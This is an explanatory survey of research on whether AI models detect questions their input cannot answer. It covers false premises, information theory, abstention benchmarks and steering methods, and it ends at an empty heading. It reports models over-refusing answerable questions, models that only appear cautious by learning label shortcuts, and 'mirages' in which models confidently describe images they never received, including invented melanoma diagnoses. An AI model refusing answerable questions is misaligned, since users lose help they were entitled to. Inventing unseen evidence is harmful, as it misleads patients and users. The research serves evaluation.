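# How AI systems can learn to recognize when their input cannot contain the answer

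## False premises and questions an input cannot settle

Many AI systems answer questions about an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a contract, but the input does not always contain the answer. Sometimes the question assumes something untrue. Sometimes the question is sound, but the input leaves the answer open. A system that mistakes one case for the other misleads people even when it does not invent an answer. For example, if it says "there is no kettle" when the picture just leaves out one end of the room, the person will stop looking for the kettle instead of checking there.

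The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and reply in text. They get information about a particular case through an *input channel*, which may be a camera, a microphone, a document, a software tool, or the context window (the text a model can read at once).

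Suppose someone photographs a kitchen worktop, or leaves a phone in the kitchen to record, and then asks an assistant about the room. The exchange can fail in four ways.

| What goes wrong | Question and input | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the premise | "What color is the kettle on the worktop?", with a sharp photograph of the whole worktop and no kettle on it | "There is no kettle on the worktop." |
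| This input lacks the information, but another like it could supply it | The same question, with a photograph that cuts off the left half | "The photograph leaves out the left half. Turn the camera and I can check." |
| This kind of input never carries the information | "What color is the dog?", with a recording of barking | "A sound recording does not show color. A photograph would." |
| Nobody knows | "How many cups of tea has this kettle made?" | "Nobody kept count. Four cups a day for two years would be about 2,900." |

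With the full photograph, the question about the kettle has a *false premise*, an assumption that the world or the supplied evidence contradicts. Cropping the photograph makes this an *unsupported premise*, which the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, because the missing half of the worktop may hold a red kettle, a white kettle or no kettle. The questions about the cropped photograph, the barking and the cups of tea are all *undeterminable from the input*, meaning that the input and background knowledge together leave more than one answer open.

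"I don't know" would be true in all three cases, but it leaves out what the system knows about why it can't answer. Asking for a second recording of the dog would be worse, because no number of recordings will show the color of its coat. The cases are not perfectly distinct, though. A deep bark makes a large breed more likely, and large breeds come in some colors more often than others, so the recording gives slight evidence about the color. A fact that nobody knows today may also be discovered later. Research on questions about photographs has distinguished non-visual questions from false-premise ones since 2016.

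### What a question takes for granted

Philosophers of language argued about false premises long before machines could answer questions. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The king of France is bald" asserts, among other things, that France has a king, so the sentence is false if there is none. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker who uses the sentence presupposes that the king exists rather than asserting it. According to Cohen's *Strawson* (2008), the sentence cannot be true without a king on Russell's view, while on Strawson's it cannot be true or false without one. As evidence, Strawson pointed to how people react. He thought a listener would say something like "You must be under a misapprehension" rather than "That is false", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*.

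Presuppositions remain when a statement becomes a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* gives the example "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", which still presupposes that somebody stole them. A plain "no" can therefore mislead. If there is no kettle on the worktop, answering "no" to "Is the kettle on the worktop red?" suggests that there is a kettle of another color.

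Belnap (1969), in *Questions*, applied Strawson's notion of presupposition to questions. Belnap and Steel later gave an exact definition, under which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that a meeting took place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives "The meeting did not take place" as a corrective answer, which is neither a yes nor a no. *Questions, Answers and Presuppositions*, by Duží and Číhalová, treats denying the untrue presupposition as an adequate and complete answer. On that view, a model that replies "there is no kettle" when asked about a kettle has answered the question, and a test that groups this reply with "I cannot tell" does not record the difference.

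Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from what sentences presuppose to what speakers presuppose. Speakers normally expect their listeners to share their presuppositions. This helps when the input doesn't support a question's premise. Someone who asks about the kettle on the worktop has probably seen one there, so the question is some evidence that the kettle exists. An assistant whose photograph has the kettle cropped out may reasonably accept that it exists and still not know its color.

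### Measuring what an input leaves open

Information theory gives "leaves more than one answer open" a precise form. Let A stand for the answer, Q for the question and X for the input. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the possible answers a, each with probability p(a), and the result comes out in bits. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain. Two equally likely answers give one bit, and eight equally likely colors give three. The conditional entropy H(A|Q,X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once someone knows both the question and the input. Subtracting it from the uncertainty before the input arrived gives the conditional mutual information, the amount that the input tells about the answer:

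I(A;X|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,X)

If the conditional mutual information I(A;X|Q) is 0, the input adds nothing about the answer once the question is known. This follows from Bayes' rule, P(A|X,Q) = P(X|A,Q) · P(A|Q) / P(X|Q). When the input is independent of the answer given the question, P(X|A,Q) equals P(X|Q), so the two cancel and leave P(A|Q). *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) applies this derivation to a model whose overall internal summary of a street scene is so noisy that it carries no information about the answer. The model then replies with whatever the question's wording makes likely. In that case, the photograph itself may well contain the answer, but the model has lost it in processing. The same fallback can produce a *mirage*, an answer that treats an absent or unrelated image as if it were the evidence asked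 about. An image with zero conditional mutual information also cannot lower the best loss a model could reach in training.

A question can be answerable even when the input provides no information about the answer. If someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and attaches a photograph of a kettle, the answer is 100 °C with or without the photograph. Background knowledge had already brought H(A|Q) to zero, so the photograph had no uncertainty to remove. When the question is a dog's color and the input is its bark, the mutual information is also close to zero, but H(A|Q) is high and hearing the bark barely reduces the uncertainty.

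The opposite mistake is to assume that an informative input must settle the question. A black-and-white photograph of a kettle might narrow eight equally likely colors to two, cream and pale yellow. The photograph has then supplied two of the three bits needed, but the question remains open. In every case, whether the input settles the question depends on the remaining uncertainty about the answer, H(A|Q,X).

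H(A|Q,X) is an average over inputs, so even if a camera's images usually settle a question, one dark frame may not, and a system has to judge the frame it has. Remaining uncertainty is also almost never exactly zero, so somebody must decide how much is tolerable, and that amount is smaller for a question about a drug dose than for one about a kettle. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) set a similar standard without numbers in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They call a question answerable if the available evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and unanswerable if no answer can be reliably determined, including when several are equally defensible.

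Whether an image contains enough information to answer a question is separate from how much a model relies on that image. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) tested whether reliance could still be a sign of sufficiency. They painted over the part of each image that the question concerned and measured how far the confidence of InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, fell in its original answer. It fell by 0.1426 on average, against 0.0258 when they painted over a random patch of the same size, so the model did depend on the relevant part. But the size of the fall distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5004. AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

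The result covers one model with fixed weights, but there is a general reason to doubt the proxy: a model can rely heavily on the half of the evidence it has. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) calls for similar caution. It uses the mutual information formula with the model's next token in place of A, which measures how much an image changes what the model will write, not whether the image settles the question.

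### Why more reasoning cannot restore what the input lost

Current models often write out a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they reply. Longer reasoning improves performance on many hard problems, so one might hope that it would also help with a cropped photograph. The data processing inequality rules this out. Write the situation as a chain, A → X → Z, where the world fixes the answer A, the answer affects the input X, and the reasoning Z works only from X. Venkataramanan (2015), in *Data Processing, Fano’s Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*, gives the standard engineering example, an estimator that sees only a noisy copy of a signal. For any such chain,

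I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X)

The proof uses two equal expressions for the information that X and Z jointly carry about A, I(A;X) + I(A;Z|X) and I(A;Z) + I(A;X|Z). Since Z depends on A only through X, I(A;Z|X) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so dropping I(A;X|Z) gives I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X). Xie summarizes the result in lecture notes on information theory: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The question and the model's background knowledge stay fixed, so a chain of thought may still recall a relevant fact from training, but it cannot recover information about this particular kitchen.

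Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give the example of a student who writes that (−2)² = −4. The student may have read the expression as −(2²), multiplied −2 by 2, or known the rule and slipped. Xu and Yu prove that if a model generates its chain of thought from only the problem, the student's answer and independent randomness, the chain adds no information about the cause. Even the best possible diagnosis is therefore wrong with probability one minus the probability of the most likely cause. If a slip has a probability of 0.2 and the two misunderstandings have 0.4 each, any diagnosis will be wrong at least 60% of the time, however long the chain is.

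A new observation can settle a question that more thought about the original input cannot. If the teacher follows up with (−3)², the correct rule gives 9, the sign error gives −9 and the multiplication error gives −6, so the teacher can tell which one a consistent student is using. The follow-up has to be well chosen, because on (−2)³ the correct rule and the sign error both give −8, and the teacher could not tell those two apart. An AI system can likewise get new evidence about A by turning a camera, opening another document or asking the user, and the bound set by the original X then no longer applies.

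Reasoning can still help, because the inequality limits what the input contains, and a model may fail to extract even that. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) studies problems in which the input fixes the answer completely but reaching it takes many dependent steps, such as working out the combined effect of a long series of group operations. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, solved these problems at every length when they wrote a chain of thought. Their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. A model may therefore guess because the input lacks the answer or because it hasn't worked through the steps to reach it. The two cases can look alike, but longer reasoning helps only in the second.

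### When finding nothing is evidence

A system often has to interpret the fact that it found nothing. Suppose that a household keeps its kettle on the worktop 30% of the time, so the prior probability is 0.30, and a detector connected to a kitchen camera reports no kettle. Suppose also that the camera covers the whole worktop, that the detector catches 95% of the kettles in view, and that it never raises a false alarm. A kettle would then go unreported 5% of the time, and an empty worktop would always produce an empty report. Bayes' rule gives

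P(kettle | nothing found) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.015 / 0.715 ≈ 0.02

"No" is now a sensible answer. If the camera points at the sink instead, the detector finds nothing whether or not a kettle is on the worktop. The probability of an empty report is 1 either way:

P(kettle | nothing found) = (0.30 × 1) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.30

The uncertainty falls from 0.88 bits to about 0.15 when the worktop is in view, and stays at 0.88 when the camera is on the sink. The detector gives the same output in both cases, but that output supports "no" in the first and "cannot tell" in the second. The only difference is what the camera would have picked up if the kettle had been there.

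A system may also lack information about where its camera points. If the camera is equally likely to cover the whole room or none of it, a kettle in the room goes unreported with probability 0.525, and the posterior probability that a kettle is present when none is reported is about 0.18. That is too high for a confident "no", and improving the detector alone will not bring it near 0.02. The system would need information about how much of the room its camera covers.

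Database designers met the same problem in the 1970s. An airline's database lists only the flights that exist. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities. This inference relies on what Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the database does not contain or imply as false. Under the open-world alternative, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown.

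Reiter's example has four teachers, *a* to *d*, and a table in which *a* and *b* teach student B, *c* teaches someone else, and *d* has no entry. The closed-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" is *c* and *d*. The open-world answer is an empty list, because nothing in the table proves that any teacher does not teach B. Most people would give the closed-world answer, and Reiter thought it appropriate for most applications, but he was explicit that it presumes total knowledge of the domain.

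The closed-world assumption fails when an entry lists alternatives without specifying which is true. Suppose a database's only entry is that the kettle is on the worktop or in the cupboard. The entry proves neither location, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter showed that a large class of databases without such either-or entries avoids this contradiction. He also showed that closed-world answers are always definite, whereas an open-world system can return "in one place or the other" as its full answer.

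The closed-world rule, which treats anything missing from the input as absent, is nearly justified for kettles when a camera covers the worktop, but not when it is aimed at the sink. Most inputs support the rule for some questions and not for others. In a photograph, it nearly holds for large objects that would be in frame and unobstructed, but not for anything else. A passenger list may be complete for one flight but useless as a record of who was at the airport. A system therefore cannot apply one rule to a whole input channel, and has to check for each question whether the input would have contained the thing if it had been there.

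### How researchers measure the difference

*Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer, with or without a reason. The main figure reported is usually *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so researchers need to report abstention recall alongside *false abstention*, also called over-refusal, which is abstaining on a question that the input does answer, or at least alongside accuracy on the answerable questions.

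Madhusudhan and colleagues altered a set of image-based science and engineering questions so that about half became unanswerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, answered 60.7% of the answerable questions correctly but abstained on only 1.2% of the unanswerable ones. When a second agent checked its answers and could overrule them, abstentions on unanswerable questions rose to 82.9%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell to 38.2%.

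Prompts also affect how often a model abstains. With a prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers, the model on its own abstained on 41.7% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy hardly changed. Such figures show what a model can do when warned about consequences, but they overstate how often an ordinary user will see it abstain. *Spontaneous abstention*, where no prompt mentions abstaining or asks whether the question can be answered, is closer to everyday use.

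A common way to make a system abstain is to compute its confidence in an answer and have it refuse when that confidence is below some threshold. Wagner (2026) argues in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that this is in effect a closed-world rule, because it treats low support as grounds for rejection and has no separate category for questions the system should not attempt. In tests on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well but barely distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions.

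Wagner also looked inside the models. At each layer and position, a model computes a long list of numbers called its *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as answerability, from those numbers. On one set of questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, against 0.54 to 0.67 for classifiers trained on output confidence. Wording may explain much of this gap, so it is not strong evidence that the models register answerability without expressing it. A classifier given only the words of each question, with no access to a model, reached 0.87. The unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary, which served as a *shortcut*, an unintended cue to the label. On questions that people had asked on a single internet forum, where words alone gave only 0.59, the probes dropped to between 0.69 and 0.73.

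The best protection is a *matched pair*, two test items that differ only in a change that makes one unanswerable, such as a kitchen photograph with the worktop in the frame and the same photograph with it cropped out. Even a probe that passes such a test may pick up information that does not affect the model's reply. To check, researchers use *steering*, in which they add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model generates and see how its behavior changes. Lavi and colleagues, whose work Wagner builds on, used steering in 2026 to alter whether two models abstained.

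## Photographs that do not show what is asked

Visual question answering systems, which answer questions about images, first appeared in the mid-2010s. They chose from a set of possible answers and never declined, so a question about the capital of Argentina could get the reply "fire hydrant". *Question Relevance in VQA* (Ray, Christie and colleagues, 2016) gives that example and describes detectors for two kinds of unsuitable question. Non-visual questions, like the one about Argentina, need no image. False-premise questions are about visible things that the image does not show, such as what a girl is wearing when there is no girl in the image.

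Ray and colleagues found that grammar alone was enough to identify most non-visual questions. For example, "Do dogs fly?" is about dogs in general, while "Does this bird fly?" refers to a particular picture. They combined 121,512 questions that people had written about images with 9,952 philosophical and general-knowledge questions from the internet. They then trained a small neural network to classify each question using only its sequence of parts of speech, without the words themselves. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 92%, compared with 76% for hand-written rules and 50% for guessing.

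Detecting a false premise also requires looking at the image. Ray and colleagues paired 1,500 images with random questions and had three crowd workers judge whether each question applied to its image. In 79% of the 10,793 pairs, it did not. A detector that used only the entropy of a question-answering model's output reached 60%, and one that used all the answer probabilities reached 64%. Generating a caption for the image and comparing it with the question reached 74%. A false premise therefore did not reliably make the model uncertain. Wagner found a similar weakness in language models ten years later.

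Ray and colleagues also showed crowd workers two systems' replies to 120 questions. One system always answered. The other ran the detectors first and pointed out when a question did not seem meaningful for the image. Workers preferred the system with detectors 65.8% of the time and the one that always answered 1.6% of the time. About 82% of the questions were irrelevant, which favored the system with detectors. But workers often preferred it even when it refused a legitimate question and the other system gave a wrong answer.

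These labels mix false premises with unsupported ones, since a photograph of a cat does not show that there is no woman in the room. Prabhakar, Kulkarni and Zhang (2018) pointed out in *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering* that random pairing also makes most mismatches obvious. They built a set of about 3.7 million pairs in which the mismatched images closely resemble the original. Some of these images lack the object the question mentions, and others show it with the opposite attribute, such as a large container instead of a small one. Attributes are harder to label, because it is not always clear whether a container counts as small.

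### Photographs by people who cannot check them

From 2011, blind people used a phone application called VizWiz to photograph something and record a spoken question about it. They could not check whether the picture was sharp or showed the right thing. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 31,173 of these questions. Ten crowd workers answered each question. They could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to use, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these replies.

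The two labels call for different advice. Someone who asks what type of soup is in a can but sends a blurred photograph needs to retake it, while someone who asks for an expiration date that isn't in the picture may need to turn the package over.

Three models trained on an older set of questions got only 6% to 7% of the unanswerable VizWiz questions right. After training on VizWiz, the same designs reached 77% to 81%. Gurari and colleagues trained detectors to rank unanswerable questions above answerable ones and scored them by average precision, where 100 is a perfect ranking. An existing detector built for mismatched questions and images scored 30.6, little better than a random ranking. A detector given only the image scored 64, and adding the question raised this to just 71.7, so a model can do fairly well here without connecting the question to the picture. Blur is a good reason to decline,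 but a system that has learned to react to blur may still fail on a sharp photograph of the wrong side of a package.

### Tests made by altering ordinary questions

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, argued that people asked to write unanswerable questions may write irrelevant ones, which are easy to spot. They instead altered ordinary questions and images by swapping a noun in the question for a related one, negating the question, replacing the image with a similar one that lacked the key object, blacking out the object, or covering it with another part of the scene. At least three crowd workers then judged each of the roughly 10,000 results. This was necessary because many altered questions still had an answer, and about 36% of those kept their original one.

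Workers' most common reason for calling a question unanswerable was that it was unclear, so many items test whether a model detects a confusing question rather than information missing from the picture. The best of four open models correctly classified 54.8% of the questions as answerable or unanswerable. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, classified 58% correctly on a sample of 100.

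Training on UNK-VQA helped, but it made some models worse at ordinary questions. One version of the open model LLaVA-1.6 rose from 21.5% to 52.5% when it answered in its own words and could reply "Unanswerable". After similar training, BLIP, an earlier model, fell from 77.4% to 74.4% on ordinary questions, and an older and smaller system fell from 62.7% to 39.2% on those questions.

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made multiple-choice questions from an existing test unsolvable in three ways. Their benchmark, MM-UPD, has 820 questions without their correct option, 919 with options from another question, and 356 with an unrelated image. Only the unrelated images remove the visual evidence. When the correct option is missing, the photograph may still show the answer, and the right response is to reject all the options.

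The main score, dual accuracy, counts a success only if a model answers the original question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68.8% of the ordinary questions in the unrelated-image set correctly, but its dual accuracy there was 0.0%, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4V. Adding an instruction that explained when to reject the image raised the dual accuracy of the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 53.4% to 72.5% but lowered GPT-4V's to 57.9%.

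### Removing the cues that give away the label

Altering an item can leave a shortcut. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) checked for this by feeding test items into the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with either the image or the question left out, then training a probe to predict whether each item was answerable.

Given only the question and its options, the probe was right on 90.2% of MM-UPD, and on 99.8% of the part where the correct option is missing. Given only the image, it reached 99.7% on the tables in TUBench, a set of 2,354 questions about code, geometry, tables and photographs. TUBench made tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and the blanks are visible without the question. UNK-VQA was much harder to classify from one input alone. The probe scored 54.0% from text and 52.6% from images, about what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

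A cue that a trained probe can find may not help a model that has never learned to use it. LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy on the missing-option questions was only 0.6%, despite the cue. Training on such questions is riskier, because a system may learn the cue and only appear cautious.

He and Chen built their own test, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model, wrote questions about the photographs, with a step-by-step explanation for each. An initial quality check left 30,386 questions. He and Chen then used a probe, given only the text, to predict which questions were answerable, and kept roughly the third on which it did worst. Qwen3.6-27B compared the remaining 4,066 unanswerable questions with their photographs and passed 926. He and Chen added an equal number of answerable questions, for a total of 1,852, of which 300 form the final test. Every unanswerable question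 has one or more of six labels for what is missing, and each label suggests a different remedy.

| Evidence gap | Share of unanswerable questions | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Too small or low resolution | 52.4% | A closer or sharper photograph |
| Occluded or not visible | 44.3% | Another angle |
| Cropped or out of frame | 11.4% | Moving the camera |
| Unreadable or indistinct text | 11.1% | A sharper photograph of the text |
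| Not present | 9.5% | Correcting the premise |
| External or nonvisual information | 1.7% | Another source |

On VAD-R, the probes scored 48.2% from text and 47.6% from images, no better than guessing. A probe with more examples, or one on another model, might still find a cue. These probes had only 300 VAD-R items, compared with 15,245 entries for MM-UPD, and He and Chen had already used the same Qwen model's hidden states to choose the questions.

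Models also did most of the writing and checking. A human expert reviewed 100 test items and found 93 correct, six wrong and one borderline. With a sample that small, the share of flawed items in the full test could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%.

The selection of questions matters more. VAD-R includes only unanswerable items that Qwen3.6-27B confidently accepted as such, so it probably leaves out gaps that such models overlook. The answerable questions were not audited the same way, and some may be less clear than their labels imply. More than half of the gaps also involve size or resolution, so whether a question can be answered depends on how well the viewer can see. A model with sharper vision might correctly read a sign that Qwen3.6-27B found illegible, and the test would count that as a failure to abstain.

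### Models rarely decline unless someone asks

He and Chen gave eleven models the 300 test questions in two ways. In the first, each model received only the photograph and the question, to measure spontaneous abstention. In the second, the prompt added "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and required a yes or no.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstains spontaneously | Unanswerable: says "no" when asked | Answerable: says "yes" when asked |
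|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

When not asked whether questions were answerable, the open models attempted all of the answerable ones and the closed models attempted 98.0%. When asked, the models caught far more of the unanswerable questions but also rejected many answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 61.6% of the answerable questions, so its 98.7% on the unanswerable ones mostly reflects a tendency to reject questions. GPT-5.4 mini separated the two groups much better. Qwen3.6-27B's 96.7% is hard to interpret because the same model had selected the unanswerable questions for the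 test.

The closed models He and Chen tested are the smaller, faster members of their families. The scoring may also understate spontaneous abstention slightly. Qwen3.6-27B classified each reply by whether it refused because the image lacked evidence. A reply such as "There is no billboard" corrects a false premise without refusing for that reason, so Qwen3.6-27B could have counted it as an attempted answer. Few of the questions have false premises, so this cannot explain most of the gap.

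Counting questions were the hardest. None of the eleven models spontaneously abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B never abstained on them, though it did on two thirds of the unanswerable questions about where something was. Counting questions may be harder because a model can always give a plausible number, even when half the objects are hidden.

### A signal that does not reach the reply

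He and Chen then looked for answerability in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They took the hidden state at the last word-piece of the prompt, just before the model starts to reply. At each layer, they averaged these states over the answerable training questions, did the same for the unanswerable ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

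z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is the hidden state, d is the direction scaled to length one, c is the midpoint between the two averages, and σ is the spread of the training scores. A question with a positive score is on the answerable side.

The direction came from prompts that asked whether the question was answerable. He and Chen then applied it to prompts that did not ask this, centering and scaling the scores for those prompts. At layer 31, it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.920 when the prompt did ask. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures at layer 22 were 0.940 and 0.945. The models therefore computed much the same distinction whether or not the prompt asked for it, but they still answered almost every question.

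The wording of the questions probably explains less of this result than it did in Wagner's tests, because a text-only probe could not predict the VAD-R labels. The direction may still track something related to answerability, such as how hard the relevant detail is to see. He and Chen suspect that the signal does not reach the reply because training mostly rewards models for answering, but they did not test this.

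They tested whether strengthening the signal was enough by training the model to move its score without the extra question toward its score with it. This raised *action accuracy*, the share of questions on which a model correctly chooses whether to answer or abstain, by only 0.66 percentage points over ordinary training. At the final layer, the average shift in hidden states from adding the extra question had a length of 10.3 along the answerability direction and 91.1 at right angles to it, so matching the score reproduces only a small part of what the extra question changes.

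### Making the model decide first

He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, makes the model first output a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then a reason, and then the reply.

Training combines four goals. The first is the usual one for a language model, to predict the reference text. The second trains a small classifier to predict A or U from the hidden states of several late layers. The third, the margin loss, works on the scores v_A and v_U that the model itself gives to the two tokens:

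L_margin = max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U))

The sign s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If a question is unanswerable and U leads A by 0.4, the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero only when U leads by at least 1, so the model has to clearly prefer the right token.

The fourth goal deals with a model that writes U and then answers anyway. He and Chen take the reference reason and reply and measure how improbable the model finds them after the correct token and after the wrong one. If g is the average increase in improbability caused by the wrong token, the route-contrastive loss is

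L_RC = max(0, 0.1 − g)

The loss falls to zero once the wrong token makes the reference text sufficiently less likely. This makes what the model writes depend on the decision it has just made. When the model is in use, the system chooses between A and U using a weighted average of the classifier's probability and the model's own token probability.

Action accuracy on VAD-R rose from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model now abstained on 86.00% of the unanswerable questions, but it also abstained on 13.33% of the answerable ones, all of which it had previously attempted. Scores on three general tests of image understanding changed by less than one point.

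Much of the gain came from training on suitable examples. Ordinary training on detailed answers and explanations, with no decision token, reached about 77%. With the decision token but neither special loss, the figure was 73.00%. Adding either loss alone raised it to about 78%, and adding both raised it to 86.33%. In the larger model, combining the hidden-state classifier with the token probabilities classified answerability no more accurately than the token probabilities alone.

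A model can correctly decline to answer and still give a false reason. One VAD-R question asks for the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model gave a number. Another method detects unanswerable questions and then has the same model complete a fixed apology, and here the completed apology said there was no blue billboard. *CLIP-UP* (2025) trains a model to use a separate measure of how well the image and question match, and that model replied "I cannot answer." Only Rep2Act gave distance and focus as the reason, which lets the user know to move closer.

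A simple abstention score does not measure whether a model gives the right explanation for abstaining. The fixed-apology method had an action accuracy of 81.33%, but only 26.00% of its replies were correct when unanswerable questions also required the right explanation, compared with 30.00% for the untrained model.

Rep2Act transferred poorly to other tests. Its action accuracy was 56.84% on TUBench and 55.38% on UNK-VQA, where abstaining on every question would have scored about 54%. The training had mostly taught the model to recognize the kinds of gap found in VAD-R.

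### Steering a model without retraining it

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) changed a model's behavior without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each hidden state as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B on 25,000 multiple-choice questions, 20,000 of which they had made unanswerable, and kept the cases it handled correctly. Some features were more active when the model abstained, and others when it answered.

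Dr. No adds the directions of the top three abstention features to the hidden states and subtracts those of the top three answering features. It does this only while the model reads the prompt. The size of the change depends on how active the abstention features already are, so that questions with a clear answer are mostly unaffected.

On UNK-VQA, correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 50.3% and correct answers fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Prompting the model not to guess raised correct abstentions to 93.8% but cut correct answers to 6.1%. Random features gave a harmonic mean of 35.6, so the choice of features mattered. Steering the hidden states without the autoencoder gave 38.2, so the autoencoder added little.

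Hasanov and colleagues included an option to abstain in their prompts, so their results do not measure whether a model abstains without being offered that option. They also used a different model from He and Chen. The two sets of scores therefore cannot show which method works better.

Dr. No's performance also depended on why a question was unanswerable. On the unrelated images in MM-UPD, it raised dual accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%, ahead of every method that rejected low-confidence answers. When the correct option was missing, it reached only 30.2%, while the best of those methods reached 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that their features mainly respond to mismatches between image, question and options. If someone photographs a red kettle and asks what color it is, offering only "blue" and "green" as answers, the question fits the picture, and the model has to notice that the correct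 color is missing.

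## Images that were never supplied

Sometimes a model receives a question about an image without the image itself, because an upload failed, someone forgot the attachment, or a program lost it between two steps. The model can't base its reply on a picture it never received, so the useful response is to say that no image arrived. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that leading models usually described a picture anyway.

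Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "mirage" in the study, published in March 2026. They distinguish a mirage, in which a model invents the input itself, from a hallucination, in which it adds false details to an input it has. The answer can still be right in a mirage. If someone asks about the color of a stop sign in a photograph that failed to upload, "red" is probably correct, even though the model had no photograph to base it on.

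### Describing pictures that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 from 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, brain scans, birds, circuit diagrams and license plates. Every question refers to an image that is not supplied, as in "What is the license plate number shown?" The models received the questions without further instructions. GPT-5 then classified each reply by whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

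The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, confidently described images they had not been given over 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as tests of vision-language models often do. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) had earlier reported similar answers to multiple-choice questions without images, and found that stronger models did not reliably invent less. However, one of its questions called for a single phrase, which left little room to point out that the image was missing.

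How often a model produces mirages depends heavily on how the request reaches it. Asadi and colleagues used the companies' APIs. In the companies' own chat applications, models detected the missing image more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought mirages back at similar rates. Software that reports an attachment but fails to deliver it would create the same situation.

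Instructions can lower or raise the mirage rate. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tried the same "visual evidence" instruction on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, giving it a black image instead of no image. In this pilot of 100 questions, the mirage rate fell from 72% to 53%. An instruction to answer directly, without explanation, raised it to 100%. A model's mirage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

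Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing image, with 200 trials each for a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered it. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma. The prompt stated that one image was attached and requested a final diagnosis, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model invents under that pressure than of how often it would invent a diagnosis without it.

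### High scores without pictures

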